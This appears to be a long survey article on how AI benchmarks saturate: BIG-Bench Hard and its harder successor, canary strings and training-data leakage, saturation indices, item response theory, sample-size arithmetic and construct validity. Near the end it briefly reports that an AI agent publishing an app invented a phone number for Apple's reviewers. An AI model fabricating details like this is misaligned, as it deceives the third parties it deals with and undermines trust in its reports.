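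- Some tasks have shortcuts. One asks which shape a series of drawing commands produces, and whenever the commands include exactly three straight lines, the answer is "triangle".
- The questions are short, about 700 characters on average, and need only a few steps, because their authors wrote them to defeat the models of 2022.

*SUPERNOVA* (2026) likewise describes most modern models as saturated on BBH. Like GLUE, BBH is still used to test smaller models. It was one of six benchmarks on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, and *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to test models trained on a larger model's worked answers.

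### The marker string

High scores can also come from leaked questions. To guard against this, BIG-bench's organizers put a long random string of characters, now known as a canary string, in the task files. Developers could search their training data for the string and delete any document that contained it.

The method depends on developers knowing about the string and using it, and it failed with GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says in a footnote that parts of BIG-bench were "inadvertently mixed into the training set", so OpenAI left the benchmark out of its reported results.

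Outside tests support the admission. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), on jmason.ie, relays a post describing a test of GPT-4-base, the version without chatbot training, on 19 tasks. The model recited large portions of the code for several, including simple arithmetic and a measure of social bias. It could also reproduce the marker, as could Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a forum post, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce it too.

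A model that can recite the marker may not have seen the questions, because the string also appears in blog posts and in the files of other benchmarks that copied it. Reciting a task's code is much stronger evidence. The post reports that Google chooses not to filter by the string and instead searches for the text of benchmark questions. The post's author considers this search weaker than filtering, because a developer can only search for benchmarks it has thought of. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that the search is stricter, since it also catches questions that people have copied without the marker. He said he would prefer using both methods, which would cover both gaps.

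### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Kazemi and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, replaced each of BBH's 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. The new benchmark, BBEH, has 200 questions per task, except for one task with 120. Its inputs are about six times as long as BBH's.

| BBH task | BBEH replacement |
|---|---|
| Put adjectives in the normal English order | Work out a new order from examples in an altered English, then apply it |
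| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in an alphabet with letters swapped, or find the mistake in someone else's sorting |
| Close a sequence of brackets | Find the first mistake in a worked solution |
| Answer simple questions about a small table | Repair a large table that faulty software has damaged, then calculate from it |
| Follow people who swap objects | Follow a much longer series of swaps, some of which refer back to earlier ones |

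The researchers tested each draft task on two of Google's own models and made it harder until both scored below 70%. One task asks whether an expression such as "(not True) or False" is true. They first made the expressions longer, but a model still got them right by writing a line of Python that evaluated the whole expression. They then replaced some of the "True" and "False" entries with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python can't evaluate.

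BIG-Bench Extra Hard is open to Bowman and Dahl's objection to questions that a particular model fails. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that their two reference models bias the test towards certain weaknesses and may make comparisons with other models unfair. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not a reference model, scored highest at launch. The tasks were still hard for it, and it exceeded 70% on only five of the 23.

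The main score on BBEH is a harmonic mean, which punishes weak tasks severely. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers add 1 to each of the *N* task scores:

*N* / (1/(*s*₁ + 1) + 1/(*s*₂ + 1) + … + 1/(*s*ₙ + 1))

| Model at launch | Harmonic mean | Plain average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best general-purpose model | 9.8 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model | 6.8 | about 35 |
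| o3-mini (high), the best reasoning model | 44.8 | 54.2 |

Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of steps before they answer, which the BBH experiments had to prompt models to do. One such model, DeepSeek R1, had a higher plain average than Gemini 2.0 Flash but a lower harmonic mean, mostly because it scored zero on two tasks. Scores of 10 on both would have raised its harmonic mean from 6.8 to about 15 but its plain average by less than a point. The zeros may not reflect poor reasoning, because Kazemi and colleagues found that scores below chance mostly came from models that ran on too long and never gave a usable answer.

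The reasoning models' gains were also uneven. These are some of the scores for o3-mini and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from the same company:

| BBEH task | GPT-4o (%) | o3-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a long list | 6.5 | 90.0 |
| Arithmetic with newly defined operations | 5.5 | 73.0 |
| Finding meeting times in several calendars | 0.0 | 68.5 |
| Judging causes | 54.0 | 54.0 |
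| Choosing the funniest cartoon caption | 23.0 | 16.0 |
| Recognizing sarcasm | 38.5 | 24.0 |

Writing out steps helps with problems that have a procedure, and it did little or nothing here for humour, sarcasm and judgements about causes.

### Scores in 2026

BBEH's room for improvement has shrunk quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists a score of 74.4% for the open model of that name, which has 31 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) reviewed the model in early April 2026, about 14 months after BBEH came out. The Google DeepMind page also lists the earlier Gemma 3 27B at 19.3%, which matches the plain mean of that model's task scores in the BBEH paper. The comparable score for o3-mini is therefore its plain average of 54.2%, not its harmonic mean of 44.8.

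| Model | BBEH (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, without reasoning | 19.3 |
| Gemma 4 E2B (2.3 billion effective parameters) | 21.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (4.5 billion effective parameters) | 33.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 64.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.4 |

A 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model now roughly equals the best score from BBEH's launch. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain most of this, because Gemma 4's pretraining data stops in January 2025, a month before BBEH appeared. But some BBEH tasks come from older public datasets, and Google DeepMind does not give a cutoff date for the later stages of training.

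The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than Gemma 4 and probably score higher, so BBEH may have little room left to separate them. The highest achievable score is probably below 100%, since people disagree about which caption is funniest and which remark is sarcastic. BBEH still has plenty of room to separate small models. In *ReSyn* (2026), a model with about 7 billion parameters did worse than a program that always gives each task's most common answer. Extra training on automatically generated puzzles raised the model's accuracy by about a quarter, to 14.29%.

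## How fast benchmarks saturate, measured across many benchmarks

The table compares five fixed benchmarks by how long models took to match people on them.

| Benchmark | Release | Best score at launch | Human baseline | Months to human parity | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | 14 | Separates small encoders from larger ones, but not the best from each other |
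| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 20 | No meaningful new submissions since late 2022 |
| Adversarial NLI | 2019 | About 56 | None in common use | Unknown | Three models scored between 58 and 71 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 48.9 | 89.8 (estimate) | 39 | Leading models score above 90 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Late 2022 | Below the average rater on all 23 tasks | Average rater | At most 6, on 17 of 23 tasks | Leading models passed 90 by early 2025 |

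Models matched the human baselines of GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU after 14, 20 and 39 months, respectively. Much of the difference comes from the initial gap between models and people, which was 17 points on GLUE, 18 on SuperGLUE and 41 on MMLU. Models gained an average of about one point a month on each benchmark, but progress was uneven, and the last point on SuperGLUE took more than a year. If MMLU's expert estimate is adjusted for wrong official answers, models matched it after about 30 months instead of 39.

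Models reached human parity on most BIG-Bench Hard tasks almost at once, when researchers tried chain-of-thought prompting. The table omits the full BIG-bench because it lacks current scores, and Akhtar and colleagues left it out of their 2026 study of saturation for the same reason.

### Parity, ceiling and discriminative power

Researchers mean different things when they call a benchmark "saturated". Some mean that the best model has reached human parity, scoring as high as a particular group of people. Others mean that models have reached the ceiling, the highest score the answer key allows. Still others mean that the benchmark has lost discriminative power because the best models score too close together to rank.

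A benchmark's ceiling is usually below 100%. MMLU's is probably about 95%, because some of its official answers are wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam found 16 official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. All 99 require an exact answer, so a physicist who answered every question correctly would score about 84% on them.

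These events can come in any order. On GLUE, models passed the human score in June 2019, but the best score then rose another three points, and the benchmark still separates small encoders today. On WiC, SuperGLUE's word-sense task, scores stopped rising about two points short of the human score. On LiveBench, the top five models in Akhtar and colleagues' data all scored about 79%, within 1.1 points of each other, so the benchmark no longer separated them, though there may have been plenty of room for higher scores.

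Published saturation times depend on how researchers define saturation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated once the best models score above 90%, and finds that the major benchmarks passed that mark at different times between 2020 and 2025. It measures discriminative power separately, as the standard deviation of scores among models from about the same date. This standard deviation depends on which models the researcher includes, since a single weak model can widen it.

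*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) uses a much looser threshold for tests of robots that handle objects. It counts a benchmark as saturated when the best control system should succeed at least half the time on 90% of the tasks. A language benchmark would look far from saturated if the best model got half the answers right. By the robot definition, benchmarks that were hard at release took 7 to 21 months to saturate.

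### The 2021 chart of human parity

Kiela and colleagues opened their Dynabench paper with a chart that puts popular benchmarks on one scale. The first published score counts as −1 and the human score as 0:

position = (score − human score) / (human score − first score)

GLUE's first score was 70.0 and the human score was 87.1. On a scale where the first score is −1 and the human score is 0, BERT's score of about 80 in 2018 is −0.4, Microsoft's 83.9 in May 2019 is −0.2, and its 87.6 in June 2019 is just above 0.

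The chart supports the claim that models used to need decades to pass people on a benchmark but by 2021 routinely did so within a few years. The caption calls this "benchmark saturation", but the chart shows when models reached human parity. The scale also hides the size of the original gap, so a benchmark where models started five points behind people looks the same as one where they started 40 points behind. Benchmarks become popular partly because models make visible progress on them, so the chart may exaggerate how fast models catch up with people on a typical one.

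More recent progress has been faster than on GLUE or MMLU. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report, which found that accuracy on PhD-level science questions rose from 33%, close to guessing, to 70%, the level of experts, within 15 months, or about 2.5 percentage points a month.

### Thousands of record curves

Measuring how fast benchmarks usually saturate requires data on many of them, not just a few famous ones. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, using results from Papers With Code, a public website that gathered them from research papers.

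Most benchmarks had too few results to show a trend. Of the 1,318 language benchmarks, only half had results from three or more dates. To analyze progress, the study used only series of successive record scores with at least five entries over at least a year. That left 1,079 series from 654 benchmarks, since some benchmarks have several metrics. A clustering program then grouped the series by shape.

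| Shape of the record curve | Series | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Long plateau, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

A plateau can occur because models have reached the ceiling, the technology has stalled, or researchers have lost interest. We can't tell these causes apart from the curves, because Ott and colleagues rescaled each one so that its best result so far counts as the top. The 241 late risers show that a plateau can end. Since nobody can identify a late riser until its scores rise, some of the 378 plateaus may also end when a better method appears.

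The selection criteria probably exclude the benchmarks that saturated fastest. A benchmark that one strong model solved within months of its release never had five records over a year, so it was left out of the analysis. Benchmarks that researchers abandoned early were also left out. The 35% is therefore not an estimate of the share of all benchmarks that saturate.

Papers With Code is also incomplete. Ott and colleagues picked 20 benchmarks at random and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They read 365 of these, and 14 contained record results that the website lacked or had missed at the time. From this they estimated that about 291 of the 7,595 papers contained records. The website had records from 95 papers, or about a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%. If later records are more likely to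 be missing than early ones, some curves look flatter than they should.

Ott and colleagues recommend building benchmarks from several smaller ones, partly to slow saturation. They did not test whether benchmarks with more components last longer, and their evidence is about popularity. Among datasets first used in 2018, the 20 popular ones had a median of two component benchmarks and the 20 unpopular ones had one. Models reached human parity on GLUE and SuperGLUE, which have nine and eight tasks, in less than two years, so combining several tasks does not guarantee slow saturation.

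Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, made a similar count for the benchmarks that developers report. They listed 52 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, and counted a benchmark as saturated if any model had scored at least 80%. By the summer of 2025, 27 of them were saturated. Of the other 25, two dated from before 2023, eight from 2024 and 15 from 2025.

They conclude that models had already passed nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025, but by their own figures at least a quarter of these had not been passed, with ten still below 80% and at most 27 above it. The remaining benchmarks are also new partly because developers choose which ones to report. Deveci and Ataman found that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark after their models do well on it and adopt new ones on which their models still do poorly.

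### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure directly how benchmarks lose their ability to distinguish between models. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level observed. If the scores cluster well below any ceiling, they call it stagnated. In their conference slides, they cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example of stagnation that ended when better model designs arrived.

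They calculated an index for each of 60 text benchmarks from public leaderboards:

1. Take the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅, as fractions between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap between them. Here *n* is the number of test questions, and its square root stands in for the number itself:

   SE = √( *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/√*n* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/√*n* )

3. Divide the gap by its standard error:

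   *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

4. Convert the result into an index from 0 to 1:

   *S* = exp(−*R*²)

When the five scores are almost equal, *R* is near 0 and *S* is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when *S* is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of these reached 0.9.

The second step uses the square root of *n*, whereas the ordinary formula for a standard error uses *n* itself. The researchers made this change because benchmarks in the sample range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated merely because of their size.

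For a hypothetical benchmark with 10,000 questions, on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, the table gives the index at three values of the exponent.

| Exponent | Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap (points) | *R* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40.4 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (the researchers' choice) | 100 | 4.0 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 1 (the ordinary formula) | 10,000 | 0.4 | 4.9 | Practically 0 |

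With the researchers' exponent, the benchmark counts as highly saturated, and the top five models would have to be spread over about 2.4 points for its saturation to drop below 0.7. By the ordinary formula, the gap between the two models is almost five standard errors, so the benchmark separates them easily.

Akhtar and colleagues tested this sensitivity. Changing the exponent from 0.5 to 1 left the order of the benchmarks much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. Changing it from 0.5 to 0 kept 23% in the same category. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by how close their top scores are, but the count of 29 out of 60 depends heavily on the choice of exponent.

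The researchers give full figures for five benchmarks, which makes it possible to recalculate the index with the ordinary formula.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | *S*, researchers' exponent | *S*, ordinary formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
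| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Only LiveBench remains saturated under the ordinary formula. The truth probably lies between the two columns. The ordinary formula leaves out variation in leaderboard scores that comes from sources other than the choice of questions, such as prompts and grading. But there is no particular reason to expect this extra noise to make a score on 10,000 questions only as precise as a score on 100.

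LiveBench and LiveCodeBench both regularly replace or add questions, and both had high indices under the researchers' exponent. New questions can keep answers from leaking even if the top models still score close together.

### What the index did and did not predict

Akhtar and colleagues tested whether particular design choices went with lower saturation. Benchmarks with private test questions had about the same saturation indices as those with public questions. Requiring a written answer instead of offering fixed options also made little difference.

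The comparison of answer formats covers 31 open-ended benchmarks and 28 with fixed options, of similar ages, so a large effect would probably have been visible. The comparison of private and public questions includes only four private benchmarks. Even if none of the four had saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, because four benchmarks picked at random from these 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that keeping questions private has no effect on saturation.

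Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The share with an index of at least 0.7 was 43% among benchmarks up to two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, and the mean index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend is not statistically significant. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes saturation as increasing with age, and age and test size are among the most consistent predictors in a regression that combines many properties. The youngest group is more informative than the trend about how fast benchmarks saturate, since more than two in five had crowded leaderboards within two years.

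The effect of test size is partly built into the index. A larger *n* gives a smaller standard error, which raises *R* and lowers *S* even if the scores are identical. Larger tests do measure differences more precisely, but the regression isn't independent evidence for that.

Akhtar and colleagues also suggest that benchmarks written by experts saturate more slowly than those written by crowdworkers. The crowdsourced benchmarks are older on average, so age may explain part of their higher saturation. But the researchers report that expert-written benchmarks were less saturated even at comparable ages, and they name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as examples that had lasted.

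BIG-Bench Hard is an awkward example because Kazemi and colleagues, who built its successor, had called it saturated a year earlier. Both descriptions could be accurate. If developers stop submitting their newest models, a public leaderboard may still list a few strong systems alongside much weaker ones, leaving a wide gap between first and fifth place. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that many leaderboards are out of date. Their index would then classify a benchmark as still working even though developers had abandoned it.

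### Measuring single questions

The saturation index treats a benchmark as a whole, but some of its questions may still separate models after most have stopped doing so. Item response theory, long used to design school and university tests, estimates how informative each question is. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) applied it to entailment and found that high accuracy does not always mean high estimated ability. Two models that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly can get different ability scores if one misses the hard questions and the other misses easy ones.

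Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, used it to compare 29 English datasets. In their version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

*p* = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

The symbol θ is the model's ability, and the other three describe the question. Its difficulty, β, is the ability level at which the chance of success rises fastest. Its discrimination, α, sets how steep that rise is. The guessing parameter, γ, is the chance that a very weak model gets the answer right, which is about 0.25 for a question with four options.

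The table shows the predicted success of two models, one slightly stronger than the other, on four-option questions with a discrimination of 2.

| Difficulty β | Weaker model, θ = 1.0 (%) | Stronger model, θ = 1.5 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (very easy) | 99.8 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.25 (between the two models) | 53.3 | 71.7 | 18.4 |
| 2 (hard) | 33.9 | 45.2 | 11.2 |
| 5 (far too hard) | 25.0 | 25.1 | 0.0 |

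On 1,000 very easy questions, the stronger model would get about one more right than the weaker model. On 1,000 questions of matching difficulty, it would get 184 more right. As models improve, a benchmark gets worse at telling them apart because more of its questions become very easy for them. Very hard questions are equally useless for now, but they may start to separate models later.

To estimate these values, Vania and colleagues needed models of very different ability, so they used 18, ranging from RoBERTa and other leading systems to small models pretrained on only a million words. They saved each model at five stages of training, which gave 90 answers to every question. They then calculated the slope of each question's curve at the ability of their best model and called it the question's locally estimated headroom.

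Quoref (pronoun tracking), HellaSwag (common sense) and MC-TACO (knowledge about time) had the most room for improvement. SNLI, MNLI and CB (SuperGLUE's task about what a writer believes) had little room left. Adversarial NLI contained many difficult questions, as its designers intended.

The gap between RoBERTa and human scores was a poor guide to a dataset's headroom, with a correlation of only 0.21 across the 22 datasets that had a human score. RoBERTa was still five points behind people on CB, yet the dataset had little power left to separate strong models. NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, was still among the most difficult datasets even though RoBERTa was 11 points ahead of people.

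To check whether such estimates hold up as models improve, the researchers refitted the statistical model without the four strongest systems. The datasets' headroom barely changed, with a correlation of 95.5% between the two versions. That is encouraging, but the four systems were only modestly stronger than the rest. The method also assumes that a single ability explains each system's success on all 29 datasets.

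### How many questions a test needs

If most questions are too easy, a benchmark can compensate by having more of them. How many more depends on the gap that researchers want to detect. For two models that answer separate random samples of questions, a standard formula gives the number needed for each:

*n* = 7.85 × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' true accuracies. The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of finding one when the models are equally good. In each row of the table, the better model makes 5% fewer errors than the other.

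| Accuracies to tell apart | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 80% and 81% | About 25,000 |
| 90% and 90.5% | About 55,000 |
| 95% and 95.25% | About 116,000 |
| 98% and 98.1% | About 300,000 |

The number of questions needed to detect a given relative improvement grows roughly in inverse proportion to the error rate. At 98% accuracy, models make a tenth as many errors as at 80%, so a test needs about ten times as many questions. MMLU has 14,079 questions, fewer than even the first row requires. Among the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, only GLUE's Quora questions, with 391,000 test items, would be enough for the last row.

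Bowman and Dahl made the same comparison and got a different result. They wrote that a few thousand examples are enough to tell 80% from 81%, and that telling 98% from 98.1% takes "two orders of magnitude" more. The formula gives a factor of 12. The second gap is a tenth as large, which alone would multiply the number of examples needed by 100. But scores near 100% vary less from sample to sample, which cuts that number by a factor of about eight.

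Their lower starting figure probably reflects the fact that models normally answer the same questions. In that case only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong carry information. If *d* is the share of such questions, the requirement is about

*n* = 7.85 × *d* / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If two models at 80% and 81% disagree in this way on 5% of the questions, a test needs about 3,900 questions to detect the difference, which agrees with Bowman and Dahl. At 98% and 98.1%, with the same pattern of shared errors, the models disagree on about 0.5% of the questions, and the test needs about 39,000, ten times as many. The increase comes close to a hundredfold only if the two highly accurate models never get the same question wrong, which is unlikely for models trained on similar text.

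Bowman and Dahl were broadly right that a benchmark must be much larger or much harder to stay useful as models approach its ceiling, and that its labels must be accurate enough that the last few percent of errors are not mostly mistakes in the answer key.

### New recipes in 2026

By May 2026 one familiar kind of test had run its course. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old recipe as text-only tasks with answers that are easy to grade and that human experts can work out in a few hours. Its main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that lasted unusually long but is now saturated. The essay proposes giving up at least one part of the recipe:

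- Add images. In an informal test, the staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models got about 40%.
- Make the tasks longer, such as a run of many card games or a very large software project.
- Accept answers that are hard to grade, and use judges who already do this work, such as journal reviewers or contest juries.
- Ask for things no human can do yet, such as solving open mathematical problems, where a computer can check the answer.

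Each option takes more time and money than a set of exam questions, and some are likely to last longer than others. On one test of tracking information through very long texts, the best score was below 40% until Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 80%. Open problems have no human baseline to serve as a stopping point, but models are making progress on those too. In November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cited AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

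Kelly and colleagues at Google took the opposite approach and made the questions easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. They regained some ability to tell models apart by changing what counts as success. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original prompt and three variants with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. A model answers every prompt six times.

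The ordinary score is the share of correct answers. The stricter score is the probability that, if someone draws four of the six answers to every prompt in a family, all 16 are right. For a prompt with *c* correct answers out of six, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the *c* correct answers. This gives 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. The family's score is the product over its four prompts. A model that makes one mistake in 24 answers therefore has an accuracy of 96% on that family and a strict score of 33%.

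| Model | Accuracy on one try (%) | All 16 answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |

The first five models in the table score 96% to 98% on a single try and average 85.8% on the strict score. The gap between the best and fifth-best models is 1.7 points on a single try and 11.9 points on the strict score, about seven times as wide. But the strict score is noisier, because it depends on only 136 families and one error can fail a whole family. Based on the confidence intervals that Kelly and colleagues report, the gap is about 1.5 standard errors on a single try and about 3 on the strict score, so the strict score separates the leaders roughly twice as well.

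On average, about half of the points lost on the strict score came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right, so the score does not measure consistency alone.

Bowman and Dahl's objection to choosing questions by their effect on particular models applies here too. A prompt entered the benchmark only if at least one model on a small panel had failed it. The final panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and OpenAI's newer models hold the top two places. Some of that lead may come from the test having fewer prompts that trigger OpenAI models' typical mistakes. But Google and Anthropic had equal numbers of models on the panel, and Google's newer models did much better than Anthropic's, so the makeup of the panel can't explain the whole ranking.

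There is also no human baseline for the strict score. Four people each answered the original prompt of every family once, and their individual accuracy was 90.8%, below the best models' accuracy on one try. This figure overstates human accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues kept only the families where at least three of the four people solved the original prompt. If a person made mistakes at random at this rate, they would answer all four prompts in a family correctly about 68% of the time, and would get 16 answers in a row right much less often. The strict scores therefore don't show that models are less reliable than people on these tasks.

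Much of the renewed separation between models comes from prompts with images, which make up 58% of the total. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position, account for 73% of wrong answers. The nine best models had strict scores of 83% to 97% on the text-only task families and 64% to 89% on the families with images. Even by the strict measure, the best model scored 98.3% on the mathematical and rule-following tasks, so asking for the same answer 16 times adds only a little room for improvement on tests of that kind.

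## Whether the average score measures one general ability

The GLUE paper presented the benchmark's average score as a measure of general language understanding, and people have often read the averages of later benchmarks the same way. Whether these averages measure such a general ability is a question of construct validity. Researchers can measure how fast a benchmark saturates without answering it.

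### Construct validity

In psychology, a construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as openness to experience. Researchers estimate it from observations such as questionnaire answers, and the questionnaire has construct validity to the extent that the answers reflect the construct. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains two conditions for construct validity that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Tests of the same construct should agree (convergent validity). For example, a model that does well on one set of mathematics problems should do well on another. Tests of different constructs should agree less (discriminant validity). If mathematics scores follow geography scores as closely as they follow other mathematics scores, there is no evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

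Bowman and Dahl wrote that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark measures the skill it stands for. But if a benchmark is valid, they wrote, a clear improvement on it should come with a similar improvement on any other reasonable test of the same task in the same kind of text. MMLU has failed this check at least once, when a newer Llama model scored higher than an older one on MMLU but not on the similar questions of MMLU-CF.

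### Tasks chosen for convenience

The argument for GLUE's average starts from the fact that people use the same knowledge of a language for every task that involves it. The average reflects that knowledge only if the nine tasks are a fair sample of its uses, and Raji and colleagues argued that they are not. They compared GLUE and the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet to a museum, from a 1974 Sesame Street book, that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, but a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside, and adding more rooms would not make the museum hold everything.

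They wrote that the designers of a benchmark meant to test a general ability should choose its tasks from a theory of what that ability consists of. The designers of GLUE and SuperGLUE instead chose from datasets that colleagues found interesting, and practical matters such as licences and simple formats narrowed the choice. GLUE has two tasks on single sentences, three on similarity or paraphrase, and four on entailment or something close to it, but none on pragmatics, which covers what speakers imply without saying it. The critics also complain that GLUE neglects negation. This is only partly fair, because its diagnostic set includes negation, though that set does not count towards the average.

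GLUE also mixes knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. Knowledge of English is fairly self-contained and carries over from one kind of text to another, while knowledge of the world has no limit. A system can get the sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators wrong because it misreads pronouns or because it knows nothing about permits, and the score is the same either way. MMLU depends even more on knowledge of the world.

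The data also come from a particular time and place. GLUE and SuperGLUE use mostly American English, and MMLU's law questions are based on American law. ImageNet used searches in several languages to vary its sources, but 45% of its pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

Raji and colleagues object most strongly to claims that go beyond what a benchmark tests. In their view, the common task framework protected against the "deceit" and "glamour" Pierce had complained of, as long as the tasks were practical ones such as transcribing speech. Once the task became "language understanding", a good score could again support exaggerated claims, as when Microsoft called its SuperGLUE result a milestone toward general AI. An average can also hide poor results for a minority of users, as happened with commercial face recognition. They recommend using benchmarks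 only for concrete, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they suggest error analysis, test suites such as CheckList, and ablation (removing part of a system to see what it contributed).

The criticism of the claims is hard to answer, but the criticism of the task selection is less decisive. An arbitrary set of tasks can still measure a general ability if models that do well on it also do well on other tasks, which only results on those other tasks can show.

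Benchmark scores can overstate or understate what models can do. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, which inflates scores. But an agent that could do a job may fail a test because it meets a CAPTCHA or a usage limit. They asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A single trial like this can show that something is possible, but it can't rank models.

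### The evidence from transfer

The success of pretraining is an argument in GLUE's favor. Nobody designed BERT for GLUE's tasks in particular, yet it beat the launch systems on nearly all of them. Raji and colleagues accept that GLUE can show whether a method works across its own tasks, and that it provided the first effective demonstration of BERT's success. The method also proved useful well beyond GLUE. Developers still download BERT in huge numbers and use encoders of this type for search, which GLUE does not test. BERT would probably not have lasted so well if GLUE had rewarded only tricks specific to its datasets.

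The defence is stronger for benchmarks that give a model few examples. Models could learn the annotators' habits from GLUE's large training sets, but they can't do this with MMLU or BIG-bench. Bowman and Dahl did not want to restrict training data artificially, but they accepted that success with few examples is clear evidence of success more generally. That evidence is weaker when test questions have leaked into a model's training data.

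Transfer shows that models learn something in pretraining that helps with many tasks, but this need not be a single ability. A model could learn grammar, word meanings and facts separately, and all three would raise its average. A higher average also does not always carry over to other tasks. For example, DeBERTaV3-large did very well on GLUE but badly on MTEB, which tests searching and grouping texts.

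### Other ways to combine the scores

Even if every task were valid, benchmark designers would still have to choose how to combine the scores. The geometric mean, which is the *N*th root of the product of *N* scores, penalizes uneven results, and the harmonic mean penalizes them more heavily. BIG-Bench Extra Hard uses a modified harmonic mean.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
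|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98 | 60 | 79.0 | 76.7 | 74.4 |
| System B | 78 | 78 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |

System A wins on the arithmetic mean and System B on the other two. They tie on the number of tasks won. The right choice depends on whether a very good result on one task should make up for a poor result on another, and we can't determine that from the scores.

GLUE raises a similar problem by averaging accuracies, F1 scores and correlations. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's example that 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. Changing the metric for a single task can matter more than changing the mean. Reporting accuracy instead of F1 on the Quora questions moves one encoder's eight-task average by 2.5 points.

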